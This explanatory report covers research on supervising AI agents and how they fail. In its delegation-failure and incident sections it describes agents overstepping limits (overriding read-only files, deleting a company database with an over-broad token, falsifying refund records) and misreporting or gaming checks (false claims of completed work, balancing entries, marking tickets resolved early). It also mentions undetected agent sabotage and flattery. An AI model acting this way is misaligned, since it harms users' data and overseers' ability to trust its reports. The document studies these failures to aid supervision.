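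Several of these stages repeated. Developers redrafted a plan until it was right, often with an agent's help. During a run, they alternated between monitoring and waiting, and sometimes sent the agent a message without stopping it. If something was fundamentally wrong, they stopped the run and planned again. After a review, they either sent the agent back to work with a correction or fixed the problem themselves and went straight to another review. Updating assets was optional.

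Supervising an agent differs most from working in a control room during the waiting stage. Some developers spent that time supervising other agents, and one watched YouTube. People who supervise this way see only parts of an agent's run.

### What developers find hard, and how they cope

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. They found that developers faced three demands throughout the work. Developers had to keep the agent doing what they intended, since agents sometimes changed the success criteria or added work nobody had requested. They had to enforce quality standards, because code that runs can still be repetitive or hard to maintain. They also had to keep understanding a growing body of work they hadn't written.

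Developers coped partly by putting more effort into the plan, including specifying what the agent must not touch. Some also passed supervision to other agents, for example by having a model from a different company review the work. They turned repeated corrections into lasting resources, such as a file of past mistakes or a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point. One developer preferred hooks because they run every time, whereas an agent may neglect written guidance as its context fills up.

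Park and colleagues expect the stages to apply to other kinds of work but didn't test this. Planning and updating assets probably transfer best, since the analyst already does both. Delegating review is less promising, because office work is harder to check automatically. A second agent could recheck the budget report's sums, but it would miss IT's agreement to pay for a facilities invoice unless someone had recorded it.

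The study's evidence about programmers is also limited. The developers learned Sheridan's framework before drawing their diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. The Reddit threads came from people keen enough to discuss their methods at length. Neither source shows which methods lead to fewer errors.

### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers far more people but in less detail. It combines Claude Code sessions with 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or sending an email. The tool calls come from Anthropic's public API, the service other companies use to build on its models.

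Claude Code usually worked for only about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

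Other agents were also closely supervised. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before intervention.

As Claude Code users gained experience, they let Claude run with full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted it more. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

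Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
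| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes a useful interruption. A user asked an agent to update a project's README, its introductory document, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

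Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. An analyst still shouldn't rely on the agent to ask, because it may ask about the wrong things, and in Huang and colleagues' tests, agents rarely asked about constraints missing from the request.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but several other explanations fit the same figures:

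- Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.
- Claude Code's default at the time was to ask about every action, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people changing a setting they disliked.
- People who dislike working this way may leave before they reach 750 sessions.

The first two caveats are Anthropic's own. An interruption also shows only that someone was paying attention at that moment. The data don't show how many uninterrupted turns someone should have stopped.

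Anthropic studied its own product and used its own model to classify the results. In the same article, it argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, a position that suits a company selling agents. Its figures are still valuable because few outsiders could collect data on this scale. But they describe early 2026, before automated review became the default for most Claude Code subscribers.

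### Human involvement and irreversible actions

The public API data include agents from thousands of customers, though almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so complex work may get less supervision per action even though more can go wrong.

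Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That rate is less reassuring for a whole job than for a single action, because a job can include many calls. If the budget report takes 300 calls and the last one emails it to the department heads, only 0.3 percent of the calls are irreversible, but that one call can do more harm than the rest combined.

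### Ironies of automation

Engineers met a similar problem when they automated factories and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial its human operator may be. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand, then leave the operator to notice failures and take over. Both tasks become harder when the operator no longer does the routine work.

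Noticing failures is hard because vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, is limited. Norman Mackworth studied this during the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they watched. From such research, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, according to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving. Researchers still disagree about whether attention declines because concentrating is exhausting or because boredom makes people's minds wander.

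Reliability makes the problem worse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. Even when it was unreliable, they noticed fewer than when they did the task by hand. So an agent that improves from one error in five reports to one in fifty may also become harder to supervise, because the analyst will find so few errors by watching it.

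Taking over is difficult for two reasons. First, skills fade without use. Bainbridge worried that the operators of the time relied on experience from running plants manually, which later operators would lack. Second, an operator needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Likewise, an analyst who returns to the budget report after an hour of other work won't know why the agent excluded three invoices.

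### What recent studies confirm

Research on AI agents gives good evidence that failures are hard to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the provided checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they didn't, they usually still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

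Most of them did check further, but often in ways that couldn't expose the problem, such as rerunning the example or telling the agent to check its own code. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents, however, had no measurable link to success. This is some evidence against Anthropic's reading, since it suggests that people learn to catch errors more from knowing the subject than from using agents.

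A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative.

Bainbridge proposed alarms because people are poor at staying vigilant. Alarms can help the analyst too, but only if the analyst acts on them. Long, Shi and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitoring system warned them explicitly, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

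The evidence on lost skill is less consistent. In a reading experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help and then lost it solved 76 percent of the remaining problems, while people who never had it solved 89 percent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they would do alone afterwards. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign of harm after the AI was removed, and people with less education then did modestly better if they had used it.

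Bainbridge worried that experienced people would slowly lose skills they already had. All three experiments measured short-term effects, so they can't settle whether this happens to office workers.

### When to look in

The analyst can usually stop the agent's office work with little disruption, whereas stopping a power station or an aircraft in flight is harder. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. October's assignment already includes a version of this, because the agent must stop if the totals still differ after it rechecks the rows.

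The analyst should therefore check in when a mistake would be visible and still easy to fix, rather than try to watch the whole run. Good times to check include after the agent has listed its sources but before it builds the 200 rows, and whenever the run takes much longer than usual.

Bainbridge also suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The analyst could build ten rows a month without the agent, choosing a different department each time. At the old pace of 240 minutes for 200 rows, this takes about 12 minutes.

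### Supervising several agents

People are tempted to start another agent while they wait for the first. The 14 Microsoft developers and researchers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) most often ran three coding sessions at once. They forgot what they had told each agent and sometimes didn't notice that one was waiting for an answer.

Even without such lapses, the analyst's attention limits how many agents they can supervise. If each agent needs 5 minutes of attention in every 20, four agents take up all of the analyst's time. Switching between them lowers the practical limit.

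Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session and flags agents that need attention. They tested it on 16 developers, who each worked for 20 minutes with the tool and 20 without. With it, the developers completed 63 percent more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at the same time at their busiest. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The test didn't require them to review code, so the additional output might have led to more checking later. This kind of tool seems to help people keep up with several agents, but they still have to understand the work well enough to correct it.

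### When agents work as a team

A person can also give one job to a team of agents that divide it among themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

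Teams of one manager and eight coders usually chose less safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. When the same model built a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, the gap was only 3 points, so a team's behaviour on one task doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another.

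The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders working on separate parts were less likely to test the whole program and discover that it sent sick patients home. When they did discover harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. These differences consistently explained the gap on the news task for only one of five models.

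The team tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work | Unreliable, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems |
| A group chat | Some improvement with two models on the sepsis task, otherwise unreliable |
| A written safety specification from the manager | Modest and inconsistent |
| One coder responsible for safety, with authority to change any file | Helped with most models on the sepsis task, but inconsistently overall |
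| The specification and the safety lead together | Most reliable, usually matching or nearly matching the single agent |

Closing the gap on the sepsis task required giving one agent the job of safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for it did not close the gap. In a similar arrangement for consulting proposals, using an older model, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score above the single agent's.

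All the models came from Anthropic, which also supported the research. The single agent is a convenient standard, but it doesn't necessarily strike the right balance between safety and cost.

Suppose one agent collects the budgets, another matches the invoices and a third builds the report. Each could do its part correctly, and all three could still miss that the facilities budget is in thousands and the facilities spending isn't. The analyst should make one agent responsible for the whole report, let it correct the others' work, and give all three a short list of conditions the report must meet.

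### When agents work for different people

Coordination is harder when each agent serves a different user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four settings in which people compete for something limited. It compared one agent serving everyone with a group of agents that each served one person and could exchange messages. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of these settings. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable result, and the third is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

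| Setting | One shared agent | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Patients seeking appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, where people made group orders and bookings, the shared agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

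When separate agents shared a computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent as groups grew from 4 to 16. Agents arranging group orders often overrode other people's choices, and more than half of the Claude groups' runs included an invented claim about someone. A person's request almost always went to the agent placing the order, but it was in that agent's context in time for the order in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

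No single remedy worked everywhere. Agents used the computing budget better with a lead agent, but letting only a lead place group orders did little better than rerunning the failed attempts. Blocking each order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46 percent for a plain rerun. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 percent. Opus 5 agents there also did better when they couldn't message one another, though they could still read shared patient notes.

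A shared agent sees everyone's requests, which is a drawback these scores don't measure. An agent serving every department head might have the facilities email about job cuts while also handling requests from people who shouldn't know about the cuts. If the department heads use their own agents, a reasonable compromise is for those agents to send only budget figures and requests to the analyst's agent. Only the analyst's agent should be able to edit the report, and the software should require it to read every waiting message before it saves the final version.

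## How delegated work goes wrong

An agent can deliver a correct budget report and still do the job badly, for example by rearranging the shared spreadsheet to make the figures easier to copy. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) calls this an agentic delegation failure, meaning that the agent departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out the task. The term covers the overstepping that leads to delegation regret, as well as false reports, wasted time and ignored instructions.

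Delegation failures don't include failures of ability. If an agent tries to match an invoice to a department and can't, that isn't a delegation failure, but reporting a match anyway is.

### Complaints from 163,487 posts

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Microsoft collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They sorted 120 posts describing failures into categories, then had a language model search larger samples for anything the categories missed. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups. A model then applied the list to the whole collection and found 6,623 reported failures across 4,367 posts.

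In July and August 2026, the team also surveyed 73 people who used agents often, 45 percent of them software engineers. Each person read scenarios based on the posts, covering five of the categories. They said whether they had experienced each kind of failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it was to notice.

| Group | Share of reported failures | What it might look like in the budget report |
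|---|---|---|
| Running too long, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | The agent spends an hour rereading the same emails and fills in no rows |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | The analyst approves a plan to use the department heads' emails first, and the agent takes every budget from the spreadsheet |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent says it compared the totals with the ledger but never opened the ledger |
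| Overstepping or misjudging authority | 15.7% | The agent "corrects" a budget in the shared spreadsheet without asking |
| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | The analyst doubts a correct total, and the agent changes it without new evidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The report repeats the facilities email about job cuts |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | The agent adds a balancing entry so that the totals match |

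These shares are not failure rates, because people seldom post about tasks that go well. They are also a poor guide to which problems users encounter most often. The ranking of the 23 categories on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with their ranking by how many survey participants had experienced them.

The collection also leans heavily towards programming. The team looked for communities about writing and administrative work but found only small, mostly inactive ones. The model that labelled the posts was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures in a set of 95 test posts (a recall of 0.66). It may have missed a larger share in the full collection, because it had already flagged most of the test posts.

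### Running too long or stopping too early

The most common single complaint, at 15.4 percent of reports, was about agents that keep running without making progress. In one survey scenario, a user asks an agent to add four languages to an app. Half an hour later, the agent has used up the day's allowance and hasn't changed a file. Another 9.1 percent of reports were about agents that make progress but waste time or money. One user watched an agent call a language model separately for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have worked.

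The usual sign is that time passes or the bill grows with no new output. The analyst can set a time limit and ask for the first 20 rows before the agent builds the rest. One survey participant limits both time and repeated attempts, and stops the agent if it starts repeating itself.

Of the 17 people who rated this kind of endless running, 11 had experienced it. But Mittal and colleagues found only three papers proposing remedies, and none of these studied agents working on a user's behalf. Their search probably missed some papers, partly because researchers haven't settled on a name for the problem.

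Stopping early made up 4.5 percent of reports. An agent may say the work is complete when parts of it are missing. This is easy to catch in the budget report because the analyst knows there should be 200 rows.

### Ignoring instructions and plans

Agents broke an explicit instruction in 13.0 percent of the reported failures and departed from an expected or agreed procedure in 11.5 percent. In one scenario, the user tells a coding agent to fix two errors and touch nothing else. The agent repeats the instructions correctly, then rewrites large parts of the project. Asking an agent to restate its instructions can reveal a misunderstanding but doesn't ensure the agent will follow them.

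In a rarer failure, at 0.5 percent, the agent carries on after circumstances have changed. In one scenario, an agent processes customer refunds through a payment system. The company changes its access keys, and the system starts rejecting the agent's requests. The agent edits the refund records directly, so they show refunds that customers never received. The user discovers this only in a routine audit.

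These failures often show up in places the assignment didn't mention, such as an edited tab or a new file. The analyst can look for them by comparing the version history with the approved plan. A rule to stop if a source won't open, like the one in October's assignment, might have prevented the false refund records.

### False reports of the work

In 10.3 percent of reported failures, the agent gave a false account of what it had done. In one scenario, an agent reports creating a document and updating three others. The new document is empty and the others haven't changed, yet the agent keeps insisting that the edits succeeded.

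Fewer reports were about agents that misdescribed the files they were working with (3.2 percent), the tools they had (3.1 percent) or the sources they cited (0.8 percent). Some of these errors are merely irritating. In one scenario, an assistant says it can't create calendar events, then creates one a few messages later.

A false report may look exactly like a true one, so the analyst has to check more than the agent's summary. If the agent says it compared the totals with the ledger, the harness's log should show that it opened the ledger. Asking the agent whether it did the comparison is a much weaker check, since it may repeat the false answer.

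### Too much initiative, or too little

The most common complaints about authority were that the agent did work outside the task (7.5 percent) and that it took a consequential step without asking (4.2 percent). Some agents got around a security control (1.3 percent). In one scenario, a user tells an agent that a settings file is read-only and asks it only to suggest a change. The agent agrees, then gives itself permission to edit the file and overwrites it. The user notices only because Git tracks changes to the project.

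Agents can also ask too often. This problem accounted for 1.2 percent of reports and is obvious from the number of prompts. Well-chosen permissions and approval points are the main remedy for both problems, but the analyst can also check for changes outside the project folder.

### The three smaller groups

An agent can fail socially in the conversation itself by sounding surer than it should, flattering the user, or giving way too easily. In one scenario, a research agent uses evidence to argue that automation has changed certain jobs only modestly. When the user says this feels wrong, the agent writes a new report arguing nearly the opposite. Neutral questions help, as they do with stored facts, so an analyst who doubts a total can ask how the agent calculated it.

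An agent that games its measure of success can be harder to spot, because the measure improves. One Reddit user described an agent that was judged on how quickly it resolved customer-support tickets and began marking them as resolved before customers had confirmed that they were. Checking a few of the underlying cases can show whether a good score reflects the result it should represent.

Exposed information may appear in the output, as when a user asks an AI tool to extract the text of a contract and finds a stranger's address in the result. It may also reach someone else without the user seeing it. Keeping separate memory for each project and checking the file before sending it both reduce this risk.

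### The serious failures are harder to notice

Survey participants generally rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between average severity and average ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The failures they rated as both severe and hard to notice included getting around security controls, acting without asking, handing work to other agents without authority and giving false accounts of the work.

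On the five-point severity scale, getting around security controls averaged 4.24 and exposing information 4.14. Stopping early averaged 2.35, asking too often 1.93, and misdescribing the available tools 1.83.

Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, so the averages for individual categories are rough. Many raters were also imagining a failure they had never experienced. People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious and about 0.5 points easier to notice than those who hadn't. Unfamiliar failures would therefore tend to seem both more serious and harder to notice, which could explain part of the correlation. But 0.6 points is small compared with the gap between 1.83 and 4.24, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain most of the correlation.

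The survey also measured opinions about noticing failures without testing whether anyone would notice them. People can only report failures they know about. Only 1 of 14 raters reported exposed information, but others may have had an agent leak something without knowing it.

The result gives supervisors with limited time a reason to focus their checks on less visible problems. They will notice a slow agent or a missing row without trying. A quick check of which records the agent changed, and whether it opened the sources it cites, is more likely to find a problem they would otherwise miss.

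### What people remember

Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to recall a time when an agent hadn't met their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read the scenarios, every category had at least one person who recognised it from experience. Excessive flattery or apology was the most extreme case. Nobody had mentioned it unprompted, but 13 of its 16 raters had experienced it.

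Survey respondents given a scenario might stretch a vague memory to fit it, although those who claimed experience were asked to describe the most recent case. The analyst's impression of the agent's behavior over six months is probably incomplete too. Adding a line or two to the project folder each time something goes wrong would provide a better record, as well as the error rate for the break-even test.

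People may also underestimate how serious a failure was. After finding that an agent had made changes beyond the task, one participant discarded all of its work and made the fix by hand, yet rated the failure only "slightly serious". The time spent on repairs is a better measure of seriousness than how bad the failure felt.

### How complaints have changed

Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4 to 20.7 percent of monthly reports. The share of reports about agents running too long, wasting resources or stopping early rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users gave them larger jobs, which offer more chances to waste time and money.

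That is plausible, but the shares add up to 100 percent, so when one kind of complaint becomes less common, the shares of the others rise even if their numbers stay the same. The mix of people posting may also have changed, and complaints about endless running were most common in communities for people who run models on their own computers.

### What users do afterwards

The survey also asked people how they had changed, or would change, the way they work with agents. Among those who had experienced the failure, changing the instructions was the most common remedy, making up 36 percent of those described. After an agent overstepped its authority, people more often changed its permissions. After false reports or gamed measures, they more often checked the work themselves.

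People who were only imagining a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions, while those with experience tended to favour instructions and manual checks. Mittal and colleagues see the experienced users as more pragmatic, but nobody measured whether any of the remedies worked. New instructions are a weak remedy when an agent has just ignored the old ones, and they may be popular mainly because they are quick to write.

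### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

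The agent had found a token on the user's computer. A token is a stored key that lets software act on an account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the version of events from Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, but this one gave access to the whole account. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion requested directly by software took effect immediately.

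Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that rental businesses temporarily lost access to bookings and customer records. Two days after the deletion, Crane confirmed that the data had been recovered.

| Supervisory step | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Probably not. The agent reportedly had a rule against destructive actions without approval |
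| Permissions | Yes, if the only token within its reach had been limited to the test environment |
| An enforced approval point | Yes, if a person had to confirm the deletion and read the request |
| Watching the run | Almost certainly not, because the deletion took nine seconds |
| Checking the result | No. It could only have revealed the damage |

Restricting the agent's permissions was the earliest step that would have stopped it. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, and Railway acknowledged that its token-creation process didn't make the choice of access obvious. Crane blamed the industry's infrastructure, and Railway used the incident to promote its own safeguards, so both had an interest in how people understood it. But both say the agent used a token with far more access than its task required.

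When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. Its answer is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation regardless of the actual cause.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions requested by software. That would help with a failure like this one, which was obvious almost immediately. But if an agent deleted an old ledger that nobody opens until the year-end audit, the window would close long before anyone looked.

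## Deciding how far to trust the agent

If the analyst's agent has produced twelve monthly budget reports and nobody has found an error in them, that is some evidence that the agent is reliable, but weaker evidence than most people would guess. The analyst will still be tempted to check the thirteenth report less carefully.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and trustworthiness is how well the agent does the task. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

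Trust and reliance often differ. An analyst with ten minutes until a deadline may send a report they don't trust, while another may trust the agent but rebuild the figures by hand because the finance director insists on it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers nevertheless tend to measure appropriate trust and appropriate reliance the same way, by counting how often people follow an AI's advice. The paper describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An analyst who trusts the agent because its reports are neatly formatted could be right only by luck. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 professionals, found that trust was associated with confidence and satisfaction but not with better work.

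### What trust rests on

Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and trust in machines, and grouped the reasons for trust into performance, process and purpose. Replacing the agent's model without telling its users, as a vendor might, affects each of these reasons differently.

| Basis of trust | What the person knows | The budget report | After an unannounced model change |
|---|---|---|---|
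| Performance | What the system does, and has done before | Twelve reports matched the ledger | The old model produced all twelve |
| Process | How it works, and whether its method suits the situation | The log shows it opening every department's email | The new model may search differently or skip a step |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | The vendor sells it for office work | Probably the same, unless the vendor has changed its priorities, for example to cut costs |

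People also infer one basis for trust from another. An analyst who sees twelve good reports may assume that the agent's method is sound, but the agent may never have had to handle a department that sent two budgets. Lee and See say that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust can lead people to misuse a system. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Distrust can lead people to reject a system that would help them, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. An unannounced model change can cause either error. If the new model is worse, the analyst will trust it too much. If it is better, the analyst may keep rechecking every unit because of a mistake it no longer makes.

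Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See say trust has low resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. When trust has low functional specificity, people judge the system as a whole, so an analyst who has seen the agent match invoices well also trusts its forecasts. With low temporal specificity, their trust reflects only the agent's long-run average performance and doesn't adjust to a sudden change, such as a new model.

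People who tend to trust automation aren't necessarily worse at supervising it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. They raise the possibility that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the evidence.

### When involvement doesn't help

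*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in the work helps people learn how far to trust an agent. In a simulation, 248 people each did six everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the agent got the right result.

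| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set weekday alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involvement helped when people had a specific error to fix. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the task failed unless someone split the step. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, and people who checked each action could correct it. But the alarm plan was already good, and people who edited it often made it worse. Averaged over all six tasks, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

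Involvement didn't improve calibration either. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result, and they counted as calibrated if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. All four groups scored about 50 percent. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would have scored the same. Only 3 to 21 percent of the people who couldn't edit the plans distrusted any given flawed one. Participants' trust in the results was calibrated about 65 percent of the time, again with no significant difference between groups. Involvement also increased participants' workload and lowered their confidence.

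This measure probably exaggerates misplaced trust. The researchers counted the plan for a credit-card payment as flawed, but the agent still completed that task correctly 78 percent of the time without help. People who trusted the plan were therefore usually right about the result.

Even with the best plans, the agent got the right result only 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for middling plans and 1.8 percent for the worst. Most failures with good plans came from wrong details in an action or from actions the agent couldn't carry out. Yet experienced developers sometimes treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Current agents fail far less often than GPT-3.5 did, but people may find their plans even more convincing. The analyst should leave a sound plan alone and save some effort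 for checking the result.

### Learning from a track record

People can learn how reliable an AI is only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers chose which answers the adviser argued for, giving it a good, mixed or bad record over the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many students adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

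| Students' starting point | Told the correct answers? | Adviser had been right every time | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | — | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | — | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how much students relied on it. The gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. With feedback, students relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong.

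Feedback showing that the adviser had a good record also made the confident students more likely to make a mistake. Their original answers were right, so everyone in that group who changed their answer got it wrong. The adviser's four correct answers had taught them to trust it in general, which didn't help them recognise its first bad answer.

These were short conversations between students and an adviser built to persuade them, so the percentages won't carry over to office work, but the need for feedback probably will. The analyst gets some feedback immediately from the ledger total and more from department heads weeks later, but none about errors that nobody notices. Even with feedback, people's beliefs about an AI often lag behind its true performance, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

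### Confidence, explanations and sources

An agent could also tell people when to doubt it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment with 210 people, who rated an AI's likelihood of being correct at 77.6 out of 100 when it used generic wording and 56.1 when it hedged. Its apparent confidence fell from 85.5 to 58.5. Hedging lowered trust, but that is an improvement only if the hedges appear where the AI is likely to be wrong. An agent that hedges on all 200 rows doesn't help the analyst choose which to check.

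Explanations and citations have similar limits. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased reliance without improving decisions, and citations increased trust even when they supported the answer poorly. Access to sources may still help people identify wrong answers. The sources beside the figures in the budget report are therefore useful if the analyst opens some of them, but they may do harm if the analyst trusts the figures just because sources are listed.

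Attempts to make people more critical of an AI can also fail. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an exercise meant to expose an AI's weaknesses, which made people rely on it less overall without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from testing "Top-2" assistance on 122 low-confidence questions. The assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and didn't change it significantly where the AI was wrong, so it didn't appear to mislead people.

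An agent's statements of confidence may mislead users. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether measurements of reliability would help users calibrate their trust better. The analyst can measure reliability simply, by counting reports and errors.

### What a clean record shows

If an agent fails in a share $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

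$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 60 clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 4.9 percent. If the true rate were higher, 60 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs.

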